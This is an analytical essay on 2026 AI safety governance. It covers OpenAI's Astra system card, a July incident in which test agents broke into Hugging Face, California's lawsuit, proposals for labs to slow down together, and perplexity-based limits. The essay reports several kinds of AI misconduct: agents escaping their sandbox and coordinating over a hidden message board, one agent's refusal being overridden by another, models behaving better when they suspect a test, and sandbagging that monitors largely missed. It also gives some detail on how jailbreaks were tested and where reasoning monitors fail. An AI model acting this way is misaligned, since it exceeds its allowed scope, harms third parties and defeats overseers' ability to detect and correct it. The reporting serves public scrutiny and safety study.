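OpenAI most prominently reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, OpenAI had other AI models write prompts to trick earlier GPT models into giving harmful help, then tried a fixed set of these prompts on Astra. Half came from an attacking model that was not used in Astra's training, so Astra had not simply memorised the right answers.

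The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older model because the prompts were designed to make models like it fail. The prompts are also far harder than ordinary requests, so the figures do not reflect everyday use. OpenAI tested the model alone, whereas the public version also has classifiers that can block an answer, and OpenAI can restrict or ban suspicious accounts.

Someone who keeps trying may eventually get a harmful answer even from a model with a high refusal rate. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one trick may resist similar ones, and a single harmful answer is not a cyberattack. But the calculation shows why the refusal rate alone could not justify the release. OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that adapt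 to the model's answers, and counted it as successful only if it resisted every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on that test too.

Tests of the whole system are more informative. Four private teams looked for jailbreaks that would unlock serious cyber help and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. But OpenAI's own automated searches found new ones, which it says it has since dealt with. Those searches had access to Astra's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, which an outsider would not have. It is still reasonable to expect more jailbreaks, and OpenAI says some probably exist for any model of this kind.

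A Critical model needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour as well as against misuse by people. To test for such misbehaviour, OpenAI gave Astra extremely hard security tasks and placed a tempting target nearby that it was not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the target in 56 per cent of these tests, and Astra never did.

That is a large improvement, but Astra may behave better when it suspects a test. In a simulation of everyday coding work, its written reasoning showed signs of such suspicion in 8.8 per cent of tasks, compared with 2.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings. On 28 September the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned "supply-chain" attacks, which tamper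 with software that others depend on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had called Astra its "most aligned model to date". OpenAI's and AISI's results can both be correct, because they come from different situations, but AISI's make it risky to generalise from OpenAI's.

OpenAI relies on monitoring to catch what training misses, but it admitted in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one experiment, researchers told both models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read the models' reasoning caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time, but caught Astra in fewer than 11 per cent of cases. Monitors that also see a model's actions do much better when the actions are obviously harmful. They caught every attack on the tempting target when researchers instructed Astra to make one,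 but they help little when a model deliberately gives wrong answers.

This weakness affects the threshold as well as the safeguards. A capability test works only if the model performs as well as it can. There is no sign that Astra held back in its cyber tests, and its results make that unlikely. But OpenAI concluded that if the model secretly underperformed, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". If a later model did this, the tests might never show that it had reached the threshold.

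The last safeguard is restricted access. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to extend access to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, the ordinary version completed 2.4 per cent of requests to build a harmless demonstration of an attack, and the Daybreak Blue version completed 92 per cent. The model therefore still has the ability, and the public is protected only as long as the refusals and classifiers work. The limits also hinder defenders, who use such demonstrations to decide which flaws to fix first. OpenAI conceded this when it announced the limits, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

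### A stop or a price

The threshold stopped some of OpenAI's work for about three weeks, then mostly made the work more expensive. OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical and released it to the public 27 days later. The company had not published a planned release date, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that time was delay.

The continuing burdens of the safeguards are easier to see. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. With a fixed amount of computing power, those models could therefore do roughly one-sixth less work. OpenAI also had to move its research into more secure environments, one workload at a time, and it warned customers that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks. These burdens are substantial for a company in a race, but OpenAI could bear them.

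An if-then commitment can be a good rule even if it only requires a company to build safeguards before continuing. Its purpose is to get safeguards built, and OpenAI built several that it might otherwise have put off. OpenAI also accepted a delay in development, which Anthropic does not seem to have needed when it activated ASL-3, because it had prepared its safeguards in advance. We can infer little from this case about what OpenAI would do if the necessary safeguards took a year, or if nobody knew how to build them. The instruction to halt was written for that situation, which has not yet arisen.

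To back down, OpenAI would have had to give something up for longer, such as by keeping Astra unreleased, training the dangerous abilities out of it, or cancelling the large training run. It did none of these, and said throughout that it intended to continue once its safeguards were good enough. It came closest by restricting advanced cyber work, which cost it some useful business, but it described these restrictions as tighter than it ultimately wanted and planned to relax them.

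OpenAI could have backed out of its promise in several ways. It could have read "many" strictly and rated Astra High, raised the threshold, or looked for a rival careless enough to justify using the clause on marginal risk. It appears to have done none of these. This is the best evidence in the Framework's favour, especially since Anthropic had loosened its own thresholds when its models came near them.

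The rewrite will show whether this lasts. OpenAI had always said that the Framework would need revising before it had a Critical model, so a revision is not suspicious in itself, but OpenAI is now writing the Critical standard with such models already in use. Its early guidelines point towards a stricter rule. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, whichever threshold the model has reached. OpenAI called fully rigorous documents an aspiration and said that it was still working on a framework to make the practice official. On 18 November it described its current safeguards, from training to release, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The 2025 Framework still seems to be in force, and it requires OpenAI to halt until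 it has specified a Critical standard but does not define that standard.

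## The Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's unplanned training pause

OpenAI stopped some of its training before it concluded that Astra might be Critical. In July 2026, AI agents that the company was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The incident shows how a developer can lose control, as Schelling's climbers do on their slope, even when it has no opponent.

### What the agents did

To measure how well its models could attack software, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each agent was a copy of a model that used tools to work through a task, and OpenAI meant it to work alone in a closed environment. OpenAI left out many of the safeguards in its public products because they would have hidden what the models could do. A research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and never planned to release, did most of the damage, while GPT-5.6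 Sol played a smaller part.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents assigned work to others, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

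Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of them, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that came up in the agents' messages. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The agents soon worked out how to cheat to get the right answers, but they had read that the scorer would also check how they got those answers. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

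The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Of the 533 agents active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined in, though a few refused. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that stopped because the task did not cover harming a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission.

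METR's findings have some limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI set the period they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says the report points out any cuts that were important to its conclusions. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so most of what we know about the company's decisions comes from OpenAI itself.

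### From the first warnings to the restart

The timeline below combines OpenAI's technical report on the incident with its later statements about the pause.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to the cyber tests; those on call advise that the tests need not stop |
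| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts the cyber tests after closing the gaps it knows about |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads staff to agents inside OpenAI's own systems, and then to the link with Hugging Face; OpenAI stops the tests |
| 23–25 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model and models derived from it |
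| After the incident | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, then resumes smaller work under stricter controls |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its large reinforcement learning run |
| 1 September | OpenAI is still holding back some small experimental runs |

Hugging Face, not OpenAI, ended the attack by cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, six days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the intrusion but did not identify whose it was. OpenAI could have switched the agents off at any time, but did not know it needed to.

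Once OpenAI knew about the attack, it quickly paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could safely resume. The two-week pause also covered some of Astra's training, although Astra was not involved in the attack.

### No written threshold required the pause

The Preparedness Framework requires a halt only at the Critical level. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, so none of the July models had that rating. GPT-5.6 Sol was probably rated High, a level OpenAI had first applied to a model in February. OpenAI does not seem to have published a rating for the research model.

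The Framework's rule about a High cyber model's own misbehaviour applies only when the model is widely used inside the company. Only a few employees used the research model, so OpenAI could argue that this rule did not apply either. But a few employees can launch thousands of agents, so a rule about wide use should probably count agents as well as people.

OpenAI's managers therefore chose to pause after the event. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had "wanted to take the time necessary" to meet its safety standards. According to Axios, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act "if we felt" that capabilities were outpacing safety, which describes a judgment with no fixed trigger. A few days before the company announced its first finding about Astra, staff told a security conference that OpenAI had slowed its testing.

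*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) called the two-week pause the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns. Forlini reported that the company described its new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But in September OpenAI wrote that it had paused training after the incident to make its research systems more secure. The incident seems to have caused the two-week pause, while the finding about Astra helped keep the large run on hold longer.

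The threshold arguably should have applied in July. OpenAI's technical report concludes that agents had shown they could "successfully attack hardened production environments", using several previously unknown flaws. That comes close to meeting the first Critical test. The company could answer that these were not the "many" systems the test requires, or that hundreds of agents had pooled their work while the Framework rates one model at a time. The second answer exposes a gap in the Framework, because METR found that the group had reached goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

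OpenAI has since adopted an if-then rule based on what a model does rather than what it can do. If its monitoring system raises the most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm; otherwise, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Staff let the tests continue on 27 June because they saw no need to stop, but the new rule would have them justify continuing. OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to shut activity down automatically.

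OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which would have left plenty of time to use the rule. However, OpenAI said this after studying the incident closely, and an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour might be harder to catch.

### An accident without an opponent

In 1962, the danger came from two armed forces confronting each other while their leaders did not fully control them, as when American ships hunted the submarine B-59. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents created the danger during a test the company had set up. No rival was pressuring OpenAI at that moment, and Hugging Face responded by locking the agents out.

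OpenAI had imperfect control over events, much as in Schelling's account of brinkmanship, because a lot depended on who was on duty and what they knew. One team had seen the message board in May, but the leaders handling the July security problem did not understand the board's importance. The staff on call in June could not foresee the consequences of a decision they made.

Pauly and McDermott's ledges also fit this case. OpenAI could have stopped on 27 June and again before restarting the tests on 7 July. Both times people deliberately chose to continue, but they did not know how far they had already slipped.

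The incident was much easier to end than a crisis between states. Kennedy could not order Soviet submarines home, and an accident on one side might have led the other to retaliate. OpenAI could shut down its own agents without getting anyone else's agreement or persuading an enemy that it would be safe to stop. The shutdown still took several days, and OpenAI was still finding and shutting down a related model on 29 July.

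Nobody used the danger to win a concession, either. The man who rocks the boat in Schelling's example of brinkmanship wants his companion to notice, but OpenAI itself did not notice the danger. The company later called the incident a "warning shot", although nobody had caused it on purpose. One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, agreed that it was a major warning and thought it might be the last.

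### Whether competition made the tests less safe

Competition may have contributed to the accident even though no rival was pressing OpenAI that week. Precautions take time and computing power that a developer could use to build a better model. OpenAI did not run its reasoning monitors on the July tests, perhaps to save computing power. It also restarted the cyber tests only two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service.

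*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports that security incidents also involved AI systems from Anthropic and Meta. A model Meta was developing hacked an outside system after an independent testing company set up the model's test incorrectly. When several competitors have similar accidents, a pressure they all face is a plausible cause, but so is the difficult technical problem they share.

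The direct evidence for this explanation is thin. In its accounts, OpenAI does not connect the restart on 7 July with a competitor or a launch date, and it had no plans to release the model that did most of the damage. The staff may simply have thought they had fixed the problem. OpenAI also paused afterwards despite competition, at what it called "great cost". Still, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August that the field needed tools to coordinate the pace of development across companies and countries, which suggests that OpenAI saw limits to what it could do alone.

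Competition probably made an accident more likely, as standing alert procedures did during the missile crisis. In the model by Dixit and colleagues, this would raise p, the daily chance of disaster. But OpenAI was not raising p to make a competitor give way, and its competitors could not have lowered p by conceding.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and unpredictable, removed their safeguards, tested them in a flawed environment and ignored or missed signs that they had escaped. It blames a company culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted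 losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and obstructed the state's investigation.

OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It pointed to its detailed published reports and strengthened safeguards, and said it would keep working constructively with Bonta's office. In its August technical report, OpenAI had blamed "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that led agents away from their goals.

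California has the better argument on foreseeability, at least for the period after 5 July. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, ExploitGym had said some tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI staff had seen the message board in May. Agents had then taken over an internal service during the same kind of test. Nobody could have predicted exactly which flaws the agents would use next, or that they would attack Hugging Face, but another escape was an obvious risk. If every major developer knows about the problem, as OpenAI says, that makes it easier to foresee. The figure of 80 is harder to interpret, because a loss of control could be anything from a minor breach of a test's rules to another break-in.

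The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI found out. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's technical report says that its own alert on 19 July started the investigation, and that staff contacted Hugging Face the next day after finding its credentials among the agents' files.

California accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. It wants a court to make the company change how it works and give up profits from the practices at issue. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state is also seeking repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would come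 to only $200,000 per defendant. The court could count many more violations, but an order to change OpenAI's testing would probably matter more than the fines.

Such an order would also give OpenAI a reason to reduce the risk regardless of what its competitors do. No court could have ordered Kennedy and Khrushchev to adopt safer procedures at sea. On 22 November, Bonta repeated in his newsletter that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on any of the claims yet.

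## Proposals for AI labs to slow down together

California's lawsuit could change how OpenAI tests its models, but a ruling would not bind OpenAI's competitors. Each company's safety policy also covers only that company, and Anthropic's releases it from some promises when competitors come close. During 2026, more and more people inside these companies argued that developers should slow down together. In brinkmanship, this would mean both rivals backing down at once, so that neither gives the other a victory.

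### From June to September

On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic warned that AI might be getting close to building its own successors without meaningful human oversight, and disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code. At about the same time, OpenAI wrote that powerful systems must remain "subject to human control" and that the future would be safer with power "broadly distributed". Those two aims conflict a little, because the more developers there are, the more of them have to agree to slow down.

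In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development, and said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any lab from slowing down alone. The employees' signatures do not commit their companies to anything, though Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. For both the June and July proposals, Axios reported no specific trigger for a slowdown and no way to check on developers or deal with one that refused.

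In August, OpenAI actually slowed down, holding back part of its work on Astra. Axios wrote that OpenAI had blinked first, because Anthropic had said a few days earlier that its own models did not require a pause. OpenAI slowed down because of the July break-in and what it had found in its own model. It would have had the same reasons without Anthropic, so this was unlike a game of chicken, in which one driver swerves because the other won't. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, offered a better description. She argued that pacing depends on whether labs give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, and not on a fixed delay. A company can do that without a partner, though competition makes it harder.

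OpenAI's chief scientist went further on 6 September, writing in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer" (Pachocki, 2026). He was particularly worried about monitoring, because OpenAI had relied mainly on reading its models' written reasoning, and its tests showed that this was becoming less dependable. He said OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. He wanted policies like OpenAI's and Anthropic's to become widely mandated requirements that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

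Pachocki also argued that OpenAI had to focus on automating AI research to stay at the frontier, but added that greatly accelerating this research was not necessarily the right choice for everyone collectively. According to Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, OpenAI reported on the day the essay appeared that its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for each human workday. However, Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

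The Chinese commentary *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (虎嗅网, 2026) (roughly, "We must not let Silicon Valley's talk of AI brakes scare us") argued that someone who says both that he must be the fastest and that everyone should slow down will act only on the first part. The suspicion is fair, but a company that sincerely wanted to slow down and could not do so alone would behave the same way. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI did pause the training and testing of its most capable models that month, after an agent escaped from a training environment.

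### Two proposals on 30 November

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, disclosed the September pause in *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November. They wrote that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and argued that cautious labs need shared rules to avoid falling behind.

Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and that each developer have to show its safeguards are sufficient before passing a limit. Under their proposal, the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But as Constantin points out, they did not say where that first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen if a lab broke it.

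In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the post, Downes (2026) called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This criticism is too harsh about the loosening, since any if-then commitment lets a developer continue once its safeguards are good enough. But it is reasonable about the missing number, because a developer cannot break a limit that nobody has set.

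On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for legislation. In September he had proposed that companies admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts with access much like an employee's, and that governments and industry manage the pace of AI together. The proposed law would also require risk assessments, testing and audits, and limit how quickly AI could be used to improve AI. After finishing a new frontier model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it for AI research, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

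| Proposal | What would trigger a slowdown | Who would have to act | Who would check | If a developer refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki, September | Too little confidence in alignment and monitoring | Individual labs at first, then all of them under shared rules | Auditors, government agencies or international bodies | The same bodies could enforce the rules |
| OpenAI, 30 November | Reaching an agreed limit without sufficient safeguards | All frontier developers | Not specified | Not specified |
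| Amodei, 30 November | For the waiting period, finishing a model that advances the frontier | Frontier developers subject to the law | Auditors and embedded evaluators | It would be breaking the law |

Amodei's waiting period has the clearest trigger of the three, since a company knows when it has finished training a model. The trigger does not depend on how dangerous the model is, though someone still has to decide whether the model advances the frontier.

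Anthropic also adopted a shorter version on its own as an experiment. For 14 days after training such a model, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. The wait could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found this 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to about 50. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85. He imagines that self-improving AI might need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level, in which case the waits would add only twelve weeks in total.

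The real delay would probably be even shorter, because Anthropic can keep using its previous model during the wait. If a new model would make research 20 per cent faster, the work that Anthropic does in 14 days with the old model would have taken about 11.7 days with the new one, so the wait delays its research by 2.3 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the delay is seven days. The rule therefore has little effect now, and more effect as AI takes over the research, which is when Amodei most wants it to work. But even a 90-day wait would delay research by only 45 days if the new model doubled its speed.

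### What perplexity measures

Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress towards their limits by perplexity, which they called OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". Pachocki had argued for it eight days earlier.

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity measures how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually came. If it gave each correct token a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, as though it had been choosing blindly among four equally likely options. When the probabilities vary, perplexity uses their geometric mean. A model that gives one correct token 1/2 and the next 1/8 also has a perplexity of 4, because 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16 and the square root of 1/16 is 1/4. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the formula is

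perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. A perplexity of 4 is a loss of about 1.39. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0.

OpenAI measures its models on internal code kept out of their training data, so that they cannot score well by memorizing it. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and that models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects the next jump in ability at 0.68 to 0.70. Assuming natural logarithms, these three levels would correspond to a typical probability of the correct token of about 37, 47 and 50 per cent.

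A very small improvement in prediction can therefore accompany a large change in what models can do, so a limit would need precise measurements. OpenAI admits that its sample of unseen code is small. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might come from how the company measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Developers would have the same difficulty choosing the first limit.

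In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes from prediction, and that most other techniques apply it to particular uses. If he is right, a limit on perplexity would restrict the source of new abilities without anyone having to list those abilities in advance. Labs would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross any of them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

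Perplexity also has an advantage over computing power, the more obvious thing to limit. A limit on computing power would miss improvements from better methods, which let a company train a stronger model with the same computing power. Anthropic disclosed in December that it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, far less than outsiders had assumed. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for many possible ways of pacing AI.

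### Anthropic's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Loss leaves out much of what makes models capable, because it describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's scores for four OpenAI models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, an overall measure of what finished models can do.

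| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan's explanation is that loss gives a lower bound on a model's ability but no upper bound. A low loss can therefore show that a model is at least fairly strong, but a safety limit mostly needs evidence that a model is weak, which a high loss cannot provide.

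Mowshowitz similarly argues that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so the company's progress in that period came almost entirely from other sources. He says pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3, so a limit would do more now than it would have in 2024.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much a limit would slow progress. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability scores at a given perplexity rose about 52 per cent as fast as scores at the frontier of such models, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the frontier gained 20 points in a year, models held at a fixed perplexity would still gain about 10. Ivanov concludes that a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, which many people who want a slowdown would still welcome. This assumes the result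 also applies to the leading companies' models, which is far from certain. Developers under a real limit would presumably also put more effort into reinforcement learning, so progress would slow less.

Kaplan's second objection is that the measure is easy to game. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, he thinks a company could, at almost no cost, change its training to worsen the loss without weakening the model.

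Even the way a company divides text into tokens affects the number. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 80. If the passage is divided into 100 tokens, the loss per token is 0.80. If it is divided into 90, the loss per token is 0.89, although the model predicted the passage equally well. A company could therefore evade a limit of 0.85 by changing how it divides text. Measuring the loss per character would close this loophole, but not the others that Kaplan has in mind. Each lab also uses its own private code for the test, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's numbers are not currently comparable.

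The third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. A model trained with rewards can learn to get them in ways its developers did not intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Besides loss, Kaplan would track how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants evaluators inside the labs, along with independent testers, and suggests that scrutiny from regulators could discourage cheating.

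Kaplan's objections are convincing against a rule based only on loss, but Pachocki had already asked for "other measurements" too. Tests of a finished model, one alternative to loss, fail if the model underperforms on purpose, and OpenAI has admitted that it probably could not reliably catch Astra doing this. A model that has only been through pretraining is probably less likely to hide its abilities, so loss is worth keeping as one of several measures. The two companies now disagree more about how much weight to give each measure than about what to measure. Pachocki does not seem to have answered Kaplan's objections in detail, but he repeated in an interview published on 7 December that "We must establish a stopping point", The Rupture Brief reported.

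### Who moves first

OpenAI and Anthropic have each delayed some of their own work, but neither appears to have done so in exchange for a delay by the other. Anthropic paused some training and evaluations about two weeks after OpenAI's August announcement, but this followed incidents involving its own models. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. His main reasons were to improve the security of the model's weights and "the quality of its alignment" (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). It is unclear whether Google, Meta or xAI slowed down in response to either company.

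The clearest case of one company matching another is the release of loss figures by OpenAI and then Anthropic. Pachocki admitted that publishing OpenAI's figures would give competitors a better picture of its progress. Mowshowitz then publicly called on Anthropic to follow, and Kaplan released Anthropic's curve twelve days after OpenAI's, saying that he was responding in kind. Anthropic gave up much less than it would have by delaying, and readers still can't tell which company is ahead because the curves use different scales. But the exchange shows that one company can make a concession without a formal agreement and get something back.

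A company that slows down first loses research time, and perhaps customers if a competitor releases a better model in the meantime. Anthropic's investors did not seem worried by its delay. According to Parekh, the company's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement. But one morning's share price is weak evidence, and investors may have thought six weeks and a 14-day wait were too short to matter.

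Caution can also help a company keep its staff. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without the August pause. Amodei says Anthropic asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. These benefits make a short delay easier to bear but would probably not make up for falling a year behind.

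Governments have begun to help labs coordinate. According to Altman, labs agreed under a White House accord on superintelligence to establish standards and best practices for safety, and he hoped perplexity could become part of that work. Amodei writes that the accord also encouraged the use of embedded evaluators, which Anthropic had already started working with. These evaluators could make a joint slowdown more practical, because a company would no longer have to take a competitor's word for what its unreleased models can do.

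### Competition law and China

Competition law may hinder a private deal because it generally restricts agreements between competitors to limit output. It is unclear how the law would treat an agreement made for safety. Under Amodei's approach, each company would be following a law instead of making a deal with its competitors. This would largely avoid the problem, but only in countries that adopted such a law.

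Axios reported that American labs and policymakers feared China would take the lead if only the United States slowed down. Chinese developers were closing the gap with open-weight models, which are especially difficult to control because anyone can download and keep them. Amodei shares the concern about authoritarian states, and wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its limits on technology exports to China. As a first step, the two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

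The Chinese commentary on Pachocki's essay calls the same proposals an asymmetric brake, arguing that a country that is behind can never catch up if it slows down. It also describes international coordination, outside audits and mandatory standards as ways to turn the leaders' position into law, and urges China to keep its own pace. This is one commentator's opinion, not the position of the Chinese government or a Chinese developer.

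The complaint applies more to an equal delay than to a limit on capability. If everyone stopped for six months, the gap would stay the same. But suppose an American company has reached a loss of 0.70 and a Chinese one 0.76 on a common scale, and both accept a limit of 0.69. The American company would have to stop almost at once, while the Chinese company could continue until it had nearly caught up. OpenAI's proposal could therefore be more attractive to developers that are behind than the commentary suggests. For the same reason, anyone in Washington who wants to preserve an American lead would find it harder to accept.

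## State threats to disable a rival's AI project

A government that doubts its rival will ever agree to slow down could try threats instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the great powers are heading for a standoff based on such threats. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction (MAD). If only one state had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, it might dominate every other state. It might also lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Either risk would give its rivals reason to sabotage the project, and a state that expects sabotage may decide not to seek dominance.

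A state's threat to disable a rival's AI project is an if-then rule that an adversary enforces. If one country's developers meet the condition, another country's spies, hackers or armed forces act to disable their project.

The main example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs design the next generation of AI without human researchers. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that such a project could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody else could close.

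### From spying to open attack

The proposed escalation ladder is much shorter than Kahn's, and most of it lies below open war. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, Abecassis (2025), a critic of the idea, sees two uses for the ladder. It gives the target a chance to back down, and it lets the attacker, who cannot be sure what will work, find out whether a milder method is enough. Hendrycks and Khoja also treat the steps as messages, each of which should convey growing discomfort with the project and a willingness to go further. The last column of the table applies that idea to each step.

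| Step | What the threatening state does | What the rival could conclude |
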